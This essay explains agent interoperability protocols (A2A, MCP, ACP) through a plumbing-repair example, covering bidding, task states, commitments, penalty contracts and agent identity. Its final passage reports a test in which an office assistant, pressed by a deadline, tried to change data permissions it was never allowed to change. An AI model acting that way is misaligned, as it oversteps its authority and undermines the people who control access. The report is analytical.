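Owners also have a commercial reason to write persuasively. Ghumare tells developers that a client may choose agents by reading their skills, so the examples are "closer to product copy than to documentation". This is reasonable advice for developers who want business, but it also gives clients a reason to be wary of what they read.

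Experiments suggest that such copy influences models' choices. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*, edited the descriptions of tools and offered models both the edited and original versions. With some edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. The experiments tested tools rather than independent agents, and both models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different for an assistant choosing a plumber today. The same mechanism still applies, because the assistant also chooses by reading text that the seller wrote.

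An overconfident bid can win work in the same way, as it did in Fradkin and Krishnan's auctions. Models in simulated markets have also tended to favour the first offer they receive. A plumber with an accurate but dull card could therefore lose work to one who is no better at plumbing, and would soon have a reason to exaggerate too.

### Ways to check a claim

The most direct way to check an agent's claims is to give it a test task. This works best for digital jobs, where a test takes few resources and someone already knows the right answer. A few tests are usually enough to identify a poor agent, but confirming that an agent is good takes many more. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of tasks, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right half the time has a 3% chance of passing five tests, while one that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance.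 To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, a client would need to see it pass 29 tests in a row.

It would be impractical to test B by having it mend 29 leaks. For physical work, a test can cover only what the agent itself does, such as quoting a price or booking a free slot. An agent that can tell a test from a paying job may also take more care with the test than with the job.

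Measured results seem to be a better guide than an agent's own confidence, as in the Agora auctions of Zhou and colleagues, but somebody has to pay for the tests. Certification spreads that cost. If each of the town's 1,000 households ran 29 tests on each of its 30 plumbers' agents, that would take 870,000 tests. One certifier could run 870 tests and publish the results. But households have to trust the certifier, which may earn its fees from the plumbers. A certificate also goes out of date when an agent's owner switches to a different language model, and since A2A agents don't reveal which model they run, a client may never know.

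Reputation uses real jobs as the tests, which suits plumbing much better. It is slow to build and puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A record also has to match the job, because a household can learn little about a plumber's work on heat pumps from fifty good reviews for fixing leaks. The experimental support is weak. The gain from past records in Fradkin and Krishnan's market could have been due to chance, and the simulation of a shared reputation score was very different from a real town, where many people might buy fake reviews.

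Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)*, combine several of these remedies with negotiation. They define a capability as

*c* = ⟨description, input, output, constraints, security⟩

which brings back much of what LARKS specified and A2A leaves to prose. For the leak, their ten steps would go roughly like this:

- The assistant searches a directory for agents with the capability (step 1), then ranks them by fit, credentials, reputation, cost and risk (step 2).
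- It opens encrypted connections to the best candidates, which send more detailed descriptions of what they can do (steps 3 to 5).
- It picks B and rejects the others, and B signs a commitment to specific terms (steps 6 and 7).
- B does the work, and the assistant accepts the result or aborts (steps 8 and 9).
- The agents and the directory update their records, including B's reputation (step 10).

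This would replace "usually within two days" with a signed promise to repair this leak on Thursday for $90, and the household could then compare the promise with what happens. Such negotiation is rare in current protocols. Of the nine that Sander and colleagues classified, only two let agents negotiate even their message formats while running.

ACNBP protects less well against false claims. It relies on "capability attestation", which Huang and colleagues define as cryptographic proof that an agent has a capability and can deliver it. Cryptography can prove that a certifier signed a statement about B, but the statement is only as reliable as the test behind it. The evidence for the protocol is an analysis of security threats and a worked example about translating documents. Neither measures how often an attested agent delivers what its owner declared, or shows whether the extra steps are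 worthwhile for a $90 repair.

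## Handing over a task and following it: A2A and MCP

Suppose plumber B wins the job. The household's assistant must then hand the repair over to B's agent and track it until Thursday. In A2A's terms, the assistant is the client agent, which delegates the work, and B's agent is the remote agent, which receives it. Because A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, the client gets only the card, task ID and task states that Ghumare lists.

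### Tasks, messages and artifacts

The client agent first sends a message with one or more parts. Each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data, so the household can send a sentence about the leak along with a photo of it. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the remote agent can answer a quick question, such as whether B works on Sundays, with just a message. For anything longer, it can create a task, a unit of delegated work with an identifier and a state that changes as the work proceeds.

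An artifact is something the task produces, which for the leak might be an invoice or a photo of the mended pipe. Agents are supposed to return results as artifacts and keep messages for conversation. This matters because a remote agent doesn't have to store every message in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some. If B's agent sends "open the valve slowly" only as a message, the household may never see it.

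The remote agent issues the task's identifier, so a connection failure can leave the client without one. If the phone loses its signal just after the assistant sends the request, the assistant has no identifier and can't tell whether B's agent received anything. If it sends the message again, B's agent may recognize the repeated message ID and ignore the second copy. But the specification makes that check optional, and without it B could end up with two bookings for one leak. Version 1.0 addressed the problem by adding ListTasks, an operation that returns a client's existing tasks. Ghumare points out that before this, a client that lost its task IDs also lost the work.

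### One repair, state by state

A2A defines nine task states. One is a placeholder for an unknown state, and the leak could pass through or end in any of the other eight:

- **Submitted.** On Monday at 9 a.m., B's agent acknowledges the request. It hasn't yet agreed to do anything.
- **Working.** B's agent looks for a slot and finds one on Thursday.
- **Input required.** It stops to ask whether somebody can open the door. The assistant answers in a message that quotes the task ID, and the work resumes.
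- **Authorisation required.** On Thursday B finds that the pipe runs behind the kitchen cabinet, and B's agent needs permission to cut through the back of it.
- **Completed.** The leak has stopped, and B's agent attaches the invoice.
- **Failed.** B tried, but the repair didn't work.
- **Cancelled.** The household called the job off.
- **Rejected.** B's agent decided not to do the job. It can reject a task at the start, or later, once it finds that it can't or won't go on.

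When B's agent asks about the door, the assistant receives something like this:

```
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-17",
    "contextId": "context-5",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "b-2",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [
          { "text": "Can someone let B in on Thursday at 10?" }
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
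```

Software can detect from the state, without a language model, that the job has stopped until somebody answers, so only the question itself needs interpreting.

To get permission to cut the cabinet, B's agent has to explain what it needs, but the approval normally reaches it through a separate channel, perhaps a link that the homeowner opens. B's agent can then continue without waiting for a message from the assistant, so an assistant that has stopped watching the task may miss what happens next. Agents can also pass requests for permission up a chain. If a letting agency's agent had hired B on the household's behalf, it could put its own task into the same state and pass the request on to the household's assistant.

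The last four states are final. The specification doesn't prescribe a route through the others, and a remote agent can even return a simple task that is already complete. Most of the moves that count as errors involve a task that has ended:

| What the client tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Sending a message to a finished task | UnsupportedOperationError |
| Subscribing to updates on a finished task | UnsupportedOperationError |
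| Cancelling a finished task | TaskNotCancelableError |
| Using an unknown task ID, or another customer's | TaskNotFoundError |
| Quoting a task ID and a context ID that don't match | The agent must refuse the message |

If the leak comes back on Saturday, the assistant therefore can't reopen the old task. It starts a new one with the same context ID, which groups related tasks. It can also list the old task as a reference so that B's agent can identify which repair failed.

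The household can only request that an unfinished task be cancelled. B's agent has to try, but it may be too late, or the agent may not support cancellation at that stage. B's agent also decides when to mark the task "completed", and A2A has no further state in which the household accepts or disputes the work. A2A doesn't define commitments, so it doesn't specify whether completing the task settles what B owes.

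### Polling, streaming and webhooks

The Monday acknowledgement in this example depends on a setting. By default, the call that sends a message stays open until the task ends or needs something from the client, so if B's agent had no questions, the assistant could wait on one open call until Thursday. A client can ask for an immediate reply instead, and Ghumare thinks not doing so is the most likely cause when developers' calls to agents time out. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this mistake easier, because one passage requires the call to return immediately and another requires it to wait unless the client has asked it not to.

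After an immediate reply, the assistant has three ways to follow the job:

- With polling, it asks for the task's current state at regular intervals.
- With streaming, it holds a connection open and B's agent sends each update as it happens.
- With a webhook, it registers a web address and B's agent sends each update there.

Suppose the job runs for 75 hours, from 9 a.m. on Monday to noon on Thursday, and changes state six times after the first reply.

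| Method | Traffic | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|
| Polling every ten minutes | 450 requests | The next poll returns the current state |
| Streaming | One connection, six updates | The client reconnects and gets the current state, but may have missed messages |
| Webhook | Six requests from B's agent | B's agent must try each update at least once, but may then give up |

Polling wastes the most traffic, since at least 444 of the 450 requests find nothing new, and each change still reaches the assistant five minutes late on average. It is also the hardest method to break, because it needs no permanent connection and no address that outsiders can reach, so it works from behind almost any firewall.

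Streaming is the fastest method and suits a task that takes a minute or two, but over three days a phone will lose its connection many times. Each time it reconnects, B's agent must first send the task's current state, so that the assistant doesn't miss changes that occur between checking the state and subscribing to updates. If the task ended while the phone was offline, subscribing produces an error, and the assistant must fetch the final state by polling.

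Webhooks fit long jobs best, but a phone has no public address, so the company that supplies the assistant would have to run a server to receive the updates and pass them on. The server would also have to handle duplicate notifications and check that each one carries the right credentials and concerns a task the assistant started. A malicious client could register an address inside B's network and trick B's agent into sending requests there, so the specification advises agents to refuse private addresses.

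A webhook can fail silently, so a sensible assistant would also poll occasionally. Polling every six hours would add about a dozen requests over the whole job and limit how long a lost update could go unnoticed.

### Versions and the break with 0.3

An A2A agent's card lists the protocol versions it supports, and the client names the one it is using in every request, in a line such as `A2A-Version: 1.0`. The agent must follow that version's rules or return an error, so the two don't negotiate a version in the ordinary sense. Only the first two numbers matter, so 1.0.1 and 1.0.2 count as the same version.

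If the line is missing, the agent must assume version 0.3. This protects clients that predate the rule. But if a developer forgets the line in a 1.0 client, an agent that supports only 1.0 will return an error, and an agent that supports both versions will try to read the message by the 0.3 rules.

The old rules differ in ways that matter to a program, even when a person would hardly notice them. In 0.3, a piece of text in a message looked like this:

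```
{ "kind": "text", "text": "The pipe is cracked." }
```

In 1.0, it looks like this:

```
{ "text": "The pipe is cracked." }
```

A 0.3 program reads "kind" to decide how to treat the rest, so it fails on the shorter form. Ghumare lists other similar changes: the state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", the operation `message/send` became `SendMessage`, and the single address on an agent's card became a list of interfaces.

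The project now maintains official software kits for six languages. The kits include a compatibility mode for agents that offer both versions, but they aren't all released at the same time. The JavaScript kit reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, more than four months after the specification. If B's developer and the assistant's developer use different languages, one of them may have to wait for the other's kit or run the old version in the meantime.

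### MCP's hosts, clients and servers

To find a free slot on Thursday, B's agent has to look at a calendar. A2A doesn't specify how it does this, but Anthropic designed MCP for this kind of work. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application that contains the language model, in this case B's agent. A server is a program that offers the host some ability, such as access to a calendar or a stock list. For each server, the host creates a client that talks only to that server.

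A server can offer data to read and ready-made prompts, but the most important thing it offers is tools, which are functions that the model can call. Each tool has a name, a description and a formal list of the inputs it accepts. Leaving out the routine fields, B's agent might call one like this:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_free_slot",
    "arguments": { "hours": 2, "before": "Friday" }
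  }
}
```

The calendar server receives the two arguments and returns a time. The design keeps it from reading the agent's whole conversation with the household or looking into the other servers, so the homeowner's $300 price limit need not be shared with it. Any information the stock list needs from the calendar goes through the host, which also enforces the rules on consent and security.

As the MCP host, B's agent therefore decides which tool to use, with which inputs and in what order. The household's assistant, as the A2A client, gives B's agent a goal and leaves those decisions to it.

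### How MCP became stateless

Until July 2026, an MCP client connecting to a remote server began with a handshake in which the two exchanged their protocol versions and capabilities. The server could then issue a session ID that the client had to include in every later request. This was awkward for large services, which spread requests among many copies of the same server. Only the copy that issued the ID held the session data, so the operator had to route the client's later requests to that copy or store the data where every copy could access it.

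The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, removed the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and a list of what the client supports, so any copy of the server can answer it. A2A, which Google created, also expects the client to state the protocol version with every request. According to Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates*, the company played a leading part in the change to MCP, which it wanted for its own cloud services.

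A server can still keep records. The release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends using explicit handles. In an online shop, for example, the first tool call creates a basket and returns a `basket_id`, which later calls include. The maintainers found that this often worked better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle, reason about it and pass it from one tool to another.

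Servers also needed a new way to ask questions in the middle of a call. Suppose B's agent asks a supplier's server to order a $60 part and the server needs confirmation. Previously, the server would hold a connection open while it waited. Now it ends the call with a reply that contains the question and, if needed, an encoded record of its progress. The client collects the answer, then repeats the original call with the answer and any record attached. Any copy of the server can finish the order, because the request contains everything it needs. With A2A, the remote agent stores the unfinished task, so the client sends only the answer and the task ID.

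### Could MCP do the whole job?

The A2A specification presents the two protocols as complementary. In the leak example, the assistant would delegate the repair to B's agent through A2A, and B's agent would use MCP to reach the calendar, the stock list and the supplier. The household would not learn which tools B's agent used, or whether it used MCP.

This division depends on a clear difference between a tool and an agent, and MCP's rules don't enforce one. B could set up an MCP server with a single tool, `repair_leak`, and put the entire agent behind it. Until recently this would have worked badly for a job that takes days. But the 2026 version has an optional extension, Tasks, that lets a server answer a tool call with a handle for work still in progress. Side by side, the two protocols now look much alike:

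| What the household needs | A2A | MCP with the Tasks extension |
|---|---|---|
| Start the job | SendMessage | `tools/call` |
| Decide whether to track it | The remote agent decides | The server decides |
| Check on it | GetTask | `tasks/get` |
| Call it off | CancelTask | `tasks/cancel` |
| Recover a lost task ID | ListTasks | No equivalent |

The maintainers also deprecated a feature called sampling, which let a server use the host's language model. They recommend that servers that need a model call a model provider directly. A server that has its own model and accepts work lasting several days is hard to tell apart from an agent.

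Using MCP alone would have advantages for the household. An assistant that already supports MCP for email and calendars would need no second protocol to hire a plumber. MCP is also stricter about inputs. B's `repair_leak` tool could require a date and a maximum price as separate fields, and software could reject a call that left one out, whereas an A2A skill describes such requirements in prose.

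The arguments against it concern what happens after the call. According to Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026), MCP clients check on tasks by polling, whereas A2A also offers webhooks for jobs that outlast a connection. MCP dropped its operation for listing tasks because, without sessions, a server couldn't safely work out which tasks belonged to which client. A2A added the equivalent operation and makes each remote agent responsible for checking who is asking. A2A also distinguishes a job that B refused from one that B attempted and failed, which affects whether the household should try B again. MCP tool developers could report the same difference, but each might do it differently.

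A language model can handle some of that variety. If B's tool has a "date" field and C's has a "preferred_day" field, the assistant will probably fill in both correctly, whereas conventional software would need separate code for each. MCP alone seems sufficient for a short job with well-defined inputs, such as getting a price. A2A suits the repair better because the repair lasts for days and may need questions, permission or a change of plan.

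Sander and colleagues expect short-term pressure for protocols that handle both kinds of connection. In the long term they expect several layers to remain, because they doubt that one protocol can be versatile, efficient and easy to adopt at once. They also found that every agent-to-agent protocol in their sample kept session state. MCP dropped sessions, but its Tasks extension restores much of that state as a record on the server and a handle that the client keeps. An A2A task works the same way, so dropping sessions did not necessarily move MCP away from agent-to-agent work.

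IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which did nearly the same job as A2A, merged into it in August 2025. ACP let a client call an agent through ordinary web requests and either wait for the answer or collect it later. Its messages consisted of parts, each labelled with its content type. The Agent Network Protocol, which uses decentralised identifiers and negotiable message formats, remains separate and is aimed more at agents that have no prior connection and meet on the open internet.

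### Building a call for bids

This example began with B already chosen, because A2A has no standard step for choosing. Its operations let a client send a message to one agent and follow the task that results. None of them announces a job to several agents, collects their offers and awards the work. A client that wants competing bids has to build that step itself, and the task states are flexible enough to imitate FIPA's version of the contract net:

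| FIPA's contract net | A possible A2A equivalent |
|---|---|
| Call for proposals | A message to each of the three agents, asking for a quote |
| Propose | A task in the input-required state, with the quote in its message |
| Refuse | A rejected task |
| Accept-proposal | A message to B's task |
| Reject-proposal | A request to cancel A's and C's tasks |
| Inform, with the result | A completed task with an artifact |
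| Failure | A failed task |

For the leak, this takes ten messages, not counting automatic acknowledgements, the same number as under FIPA's rules. But A2A has no standard label to mark the first message as an enquiry. If A's agent reads "Can you fix this by Friday?" as an order, it may book a visit instead of sending a quote. The assistant can try to cancel once it has chosen B, but A's agent may not be able to stop the job in time, and both plumbers could turn up.

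It would be safer to ask for quotes as plain messages and open a task only with the winner. As in Smith's original protocol, that takes eight messages, and A and C never hear that they lost. The assistant also can't insist on this approach, because the remote agent decides whether to reply with a message or a task. B's quote would then belong to no task, so the assistant would have to repeat the $90 and the Thursday appointment when it places the order, and make sure that B's agent still agrees to both.

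Neither method gives the household a standard way to set a deadline for bids or invalidate late ones. An A2A extension could add a deadline, a price field and a marker for enquiries. But unless assistant developers agree on the same extension, B's agent will have to support a different bidding procedure for each assistant that sends it work.

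## Commitments: what agents owe each other

The bidding ends with B's agent agreeing to repair the leak on Thursday for $90, however the household runs it. Under FIPA's definitions, that agreement describes an intention inside B's software, which the household can't inspect. Singh proposed defining a message by the commitment it creates, meaning an obligation that one agent owes another. Anyone who can read the messages can record that commitment.

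### Meaning as a public obligation

In an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid, whatever the person meant by it. Singh used this example to argue that agents' messages should work the same way, so that an agent that sends "promise" has promised even if it never intended to deliver.

Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh divided the meaning of a message into claims that the receiver may challenge. If B's agent informs the household that B is free on Thursday, it commits itself to three claims:

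- B is free on Thursday.
- The agent believes that B is free.
- The agent is in a position to know.

The household can test the first claim by trying to book Thursday, and the third by asking an outside authority, such as a trade association that tracks which agents speak for which plumbers. The second brings back the old problem of private beliefs, and Singh accepted that outsiders can't reliably test it in an open system. The proposal keeps sincerity as part of a message's meaning, but protocol designers can build and check their protocols without it.

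A common way to write a commitment is:

```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)
```

If the condition comes true, the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the result. Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, use one symbol for conditional commitments and another for unconditional ones, but a single form is enough here, with "true" as the condition when nothing remains to be met. They define six operations:

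| Operation | Who performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | B's agent offers to do the repair |
| Discharge | Debtor | B repairs the leak |
| Cancel | Debtor | B withdraws |
| Release | Creditor | The household tells B not to come |
| Assign | Creditor | The household moves out and passes its right to the repair to the next tenant |
| Delegate | Debtor | B passes the job to another plumber, who now owes the repair |

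Cancelling and releasing both end a commitment without a repair, but it matters which side ends it. When the household asks to cancel an A2A task, for instance, its request is closer to a release.

Delegation looks risky for the household because, as Yolum and Singh define it, B's commitment ends and the new plumber's begins without either the household or the new plumber having to agree. A real system would need rules about when an agent may use each operation. Singh called such rules metacommitments, or commitments about other commitments.

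### From bid to payment

B's bid and the household's acceptance create two commitments, one for the repair and one for the money:

| Event | Commitments now in force |
|---|---|
| B's agent bids on Monday | C(plumber-b, household, household accepts, B repairs the leak by Thursday night) |
| The household accepts | C(plumber-b, household, true, B repairs the leak by Thursday night) and C(household, plumber-b, B repairs the leak by Thursday night, household pays $90 by Sunday) |
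| B repairs the leak on Thursday | C(household, plumber-b, true, household pays $90 by Sunday) |
| The household pays | None |

If Thursday night passes without a repair, B has broken its commitment. The household keeps the $90, because its own commitment never takes effect. Yolum and Singh treat any unconditional commitment still open at the end of an exchange as a sign that somebody has defaulted. Deadlines matter because without one B could keep claiming that the repair was still to come.

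The exact wording matters too. Suppose the condition for payment were just "the leak is repaired", and the homeowner's brother fixed it on Wednesday. Under Yolum and Singh's rules, a condition counts as met no matter who brings it about. B's commitment would end, and the household would owe B $90 even though the brother did the work.

Singh expected agents to break commitments sometimes, and suggested that a metacommitment could set out what the debtor then owes instead. For the leak, it might be:

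```
C(plumber-b, household, B withdraws, B pays the household $40)
```

### What an observer can't tell from the messages

An observer can keep a running list of commitments without seeing either agent's code. The list gives more information than a check of message order. If a merchant sends a quote, a customer accepts it and nothing else happens, every message was in order, but the list shows that the merchant owes the goods and the customer owes the money.

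An observer who sees only the agents' messages can't verify that a repair was done. If B's agent reports that the leak is fixed and the household's assistant reports that nobody came, the observer can't tell which is true. The same problem affects contracts with exceptions, such as one that excuses B if the van breaks down. Sandholm and Lesser point out in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001) that when only one party can see an event, that party may have a reason to lie about it.

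Even when both sides agree that B came, they may disagree about whether a pipe that still drips once an hour counts as repaired. In Singh's scheme, every commitment belongs to a group or institution, which can rule on some kinds of dispute, but someone would still have to inspect the pipe.

The two sides can also hold different records. Suppose B's agent withdraws its bid at 11:58 and the household's assistant accepts it at 11:59, before the withdrawal arrives. B's agent concludes that there is no deal, while the assistant concludes that B is coming on Thursday. They lack what *Tosca* (2017) calls commitment alignment, which means that agents reach compatible conclusions about their commitments without a central record. The paper presents a way to generate protocols that support alignment. In this case, a simple remedy would be to keep bids open until the deadline, so that B's agent can't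 withdraw while an acceptance is on its way.

### Skipping steps

Commitments also give agents a way to depart from a fixed script. Yolum and Singh used NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods, as their example. Leaving out the banks, it has six steps:

1. The customer asks for a quote.
2. The merchant sends one.
3. The customer accepts.
4. The merchant delivers the goods in encrypted form.
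5. The customer sends a payment order.
6. The merchant sends a receipt containing the key.

Programmers usually write such a protocol as a fixed sequence, in which any other order is an error. Yolum and Singh instead defined each message by the facts and commitments it creates, and let agents take any route that leaves no commitment open. A merchant can then send an unrequested quote as an advertisement, or deliver goods before the customer accepts, as with trial software. When they gave these definitions to a planning program, it found two ways for a customer to end up with the goods and owe the price. In both, the customer accepts and the merchant delivers, but only one starts with a quote.

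The shorter route would suit an emergency. If water is coming through the ceiling, the household can skip the bidding and send plumber C a message offering $120 for a repair today. C owes nothing, but if C fixes the leak today, the household owes C $120.

Skipping a step can also put an agent at risk. If B is already in the street and mends the pipe before the household has accepted anything, the household has no commitment to pay. NetBill's merchant can safely deliver early because the goods are useless without the key, but the household can use the mended pipe whether or not it pays. Before skipping a step, an agent therefore has to work out which commitment that step would have created.

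Agents that can't reason this way can run a conventional program with fixed states, prepared in advance. Yolum and Singh describe how to turn commitments into such a program in *Commitment Machines*. There is little evidence that all this works in practice. The planner handled one simplified protocol, with the reasoning rules translated by hand, and Yolum and Singh did not study whether agents would comply.

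### Paying to leave

In Smith's contract net, a manager could cancel a contract without penalty, even after the contractor had done part of the work. Sandholm and Lesser note that this was acceptable only because the wasted effort didn't matter to the contractor. Later systems for self-interested agents usually made every contract fully binding, so a contractor couldn't drop one to take a much better offer.

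A contract that lists the events that excuse each side could quickly grow long, because ten events that may or may not happen have 1,024 combinations. Some events would also be visible to only one side. Sandholm and Lesser proposed levelled commitment contracts, which set a price for the work and a penalty for each side. Either side may leave at any time by paying its penalty, without giving a reason that someone would have to check.

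Suppose the household had awarded the job to plumber A for $70, with a $40 penalty for leaving. On Wednesday, somebody else offers A $150 for the same amount of work at the same time. A pays the household $40 and takes the other job, and the household hires B for $90.

| | If A stays | If A leaves | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber A | Earns $70 | Earns $150 − $40 = $110 | $40 |
| Household | Pays $70 | Pays $90 − $40 = $50 | $20 |

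Both sides gain if the penalty is between $20, the extra cost of hiring B, and $80, the extra income from A's new job. If the penalty were smaller, A would leave and the household would lose money, but if it were larger, A would stay and neither would gain.

The two sides have to choose the penalty before they know these figures, so it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose A's new offer were $115 and the household had to hire C for $120. A would still leave, because it would have $75 after paying the $40 penalty, $5 more than the original $70. But the household would pay $80 after receiving the penalty, $10 more than planned, so the two together would be $5 worse off.

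Sandholm and Lesser proved that, on average, a levelled contract can still be better for both sides than any binding one. This holds if the plumber has some chance of an outside offer higher than the household expects to pay elsewhere, or if the household has some chance of finding a price lower than the plumber expects to earn elsewhere. The proof assumes that outside offers have limits, so a high enough penalty makes a levelled contract binding in practice. Levelled contracts as a class are therefore never worse than binding ones.

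Levelled contracts can make a deal possible where no binding contract would work. In one of their examples, adapted here to plumbing, the household's best alternative is equally likely to be any price from $0 to $100, and the plumber's any price from $0 to $110. The household expects to pay $50 elsewhere and the plumber expects to earn $55, so no fixed price suits both. But both gain from a contract at $52.50 that lets the household withdraw by paying $30 and the plumber by paying $20. The household's expected cost falls to about $46, and the plumber's expected income rises to about $62.

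### Waiting for the other side to leave first

These gains are smaller than they could be, because each side has a reason to wait. If the household cancels first, A avoids the penalty, collects the household's penalty and can still take the $150 job. A plumber who must decide without knowing what the household will do should leave only if the new offer is above

*threshold* = *price* + (*own penalty* + *q* × *household's penalty*) / (1 − *q*)

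where *q* is the chance that the household will cancel. Suppose the household's penalty is also $40:

| Chance that the household cancels | Offer at which A leaves |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above $110 |
| 1 in 5 | Above $130 |
| 1 in 3 | Above $150 |
| 1 in 2 | Above $190 |

Once the chance passes one in three, A turns down the $150 job and waits. If the household doesn't cancel, A repairs the leak for $70, and the $40 and $20 gains are lost. Sandholm and Lesser call such contracts "inefficiently kept". In their example, waiting raises the plumber's threshold from $72.50 to about $87, and the gains reported above account for this.

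The problem disappears if only one side's prospects are uncertain. If the household has no prospect of a cheaper repair, it has no reason to cancel, so A gains nothing by waiting and should take any offer above $110.

The side that decides last whether to leave the contract also has an advantage, because if the other leaves first, it can stay silent and collect the penalty. Both sides therefore have a reason to delay. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that each side send its decision in encrypted form and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision. They also suggest penalties that rise over time, mainly to prevent endless rounds of cancelling and re-contracting. Rising penalties would also suit the household, which can replace a plumber more easily on Monday than on Thursday night. In a later model by An and Lesser (2011), the agents bargain over the penalty as well as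 the price.

All of this assumes that the side that leaves actually pays. Between strangers, that needs some means of enforcement.

### What an A2A task obliges anyone to do

A2A has no field for a debtor, a creditor or a penalty. The task comes closest to a contract, but its states only report progress, as their definitions in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* make clear:

| State | What it reports | What it leaves open |
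|---|---|---|
| Submitted | B's agent has acknowledged the request | Whether B has promised anything |
| Working | B's agent is dealing with it | Whether B may still drop the job |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | Whether the household agrees and owes $90 |
| Failed | The task ended in an error | Whether B must try again |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion | Who pays for a wasted trip |

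An agent that reports a task as "working" has not promised to finish it. The agent may still reject the task, and A2A attaches no consequence to doing so. The protocol's named errors don't establish what agents owe each other either. For example, the error for cancelling too late doesn't determine whether the household has to pay.

A task state therefore creates no obligation, remedy or penalty, but the text of a message may. If B's agent writes "I'll come on Thursday for $90" and the household accepts, B and the household may well have an ordinary legal contract, and the task's history would be useful evidence of it. But each side's language model has to work out the terms from the prose, and the two may interpret them differently. An A2A extension could state the terms, including the penalty, in separate fields if both developers supported it.

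### An analysis of governance gaps

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) looked for what MCP, A2A and ACP "cannot express". They also examined the Agent Network Protocol and ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for agents' identities and reputations. They scored each protocol on six functions: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, referring decisions to humans, and keeping an audit trail. They gave two points for full support of a function and one for partial support, for a maximum of 12. ACP and ERC-8004 scored two each, MCP and A2A one each, and the Agent Network Protocol none.

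Some of the descriptions behind these scores look wrong, most seriously the one of IBM's ACP. Kang and Diponegoro say it has negotiation messages such as "propose", "accept", "reject" and "counter", and so give it partial credit for deliberation. But BeeAI's *How Agent Runs Work In ACP*, part of the protocol's early documentation, describes web requests that start, resume and cancel an agent's work. IBM's *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?* also presents it as a protocol built on standard web conventions. Without the negotiation messages, ACP would lose one of its two points. Yuan and colleagues attribute a protocol called ACP to a different developer, AgentUnion, but Kang and Diponegoro name IBM, so a mix-up over the initials doesn't obviously explain the error. By the time of the analysis, IBM's ACP had also merged into A2A, and its code repository, i-am-bee's *Agent Communication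 Protocol (ACP)*, had been closed to changes for ten months.

Kang and Diponegoro's account of A2A has smaller errors. They say A2A moved to the Linux Foundation in 2026, but Ghumare dates the move to June 2025. They describe Agent Cards as JSON-LD, a format for linked data, when the cards are ordinary JSON. They also credit version 1.0.1 with introducing extensions, although version 1.0 already had a standard header for them.

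One of A2A's scores also seems too harsh. Kang and Diponegoro count human referral as absent, but A2A has states that pause a task until somebody supplies an answer or approval. By their definition, a feature that covers part of a function should earn partial credit. MCP's only point was for its audit trail and depended partly on sessions, which MCP removed the following month.

These corrections change some scores but not the main finding that the protocols lack voting. That finding has little bearing on what B owes the household, because the six functions concern how a group of agents reaches a joint decision, such as whether a system design meets compliance rules. None of them covers commitments, remedies or penalties. Of the six, an audit trail would help most with the leak, because a log that neither side could alter unnoticed would make it easier to sort out a withdrawal and an acceptance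 that crossed in transit.

### A rule-based arbiter

Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes an arbiter, a separate program written in ordinary code, that applies fixed rules to decide whether there is a deal. Language models find the other party and handle the conversation, but they don't make that decision, because they might reveal a private price limit or agree to more than their owner allowed. The account comes from the design's developer, Babak Hodjat, Cognizant's chief AI officer.

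For the leak, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The household gives the arbiter a mandate, a record of what it has authorised, with a limit of $300.
2. B submits a sealed bid with a minimum of $90.
3. The arbiter compares the two and finds that a deal is possible.
4. The homeowner approves the deal separately before any money moves.

Any price from $90 to $300 would satisfy both limits, so the arbiter's pricing rule would decide how to divide the $210 between them.

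Cognizant's demonstration uses a fictional hotel. A guest's agent submits dates, the number of guests and a maximum price. The arbiter approves one booking and refuses another with different dates and a lower maximum. It also restricts repeated attempts under the same booking conditions, since a buyer could otherwise use them to find the seller's minimum. If that minimum were a whole number of dollars up to $300, an agent could find it in at most nine attempts by halving the range each time. Even with the restriction, an agent might learn something about the minimum by asking about slightly different dates.

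The demonstration shows that the rules can produce both outcomes, but it is not an independent test, and Hodjat calls the arbiter a "minimum viable implementation". The arbiter makes the agreement more definite than an exchange between two language models would. But the account describes no remedy if the hotel has no room when the guest arrives, or if B never comes.

A levelled commitment contract could fill part of that gap. If the arbiter held a $40 deposit from each side, the household wouldn't have to chase B for the penalty. The arbiter would still need a reliable report of whether B had repaired the leak before returning the money.

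## How an agent proves whom it acts for

Before the household pays B a $40 deposit, each side's agent has to check the other. Such checks involve three questions:

- Identity: which agent is this?
- Representation: whom does it act for?
- Permission: what has that person allowed it to do?

For a human customer, one login usually answers all three questions. Someone who signs in to B's website with the homeowner's password is probably the homeowner, who may do anything the account allows. With an agent, answering one question may not answer the others. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day, and the assistant tried to change the permissions itself. It was clear which agent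 this was and whom it was helping, but nobody had allowed it to change permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: someone gets a program to use its privileges for a person who lacks them.

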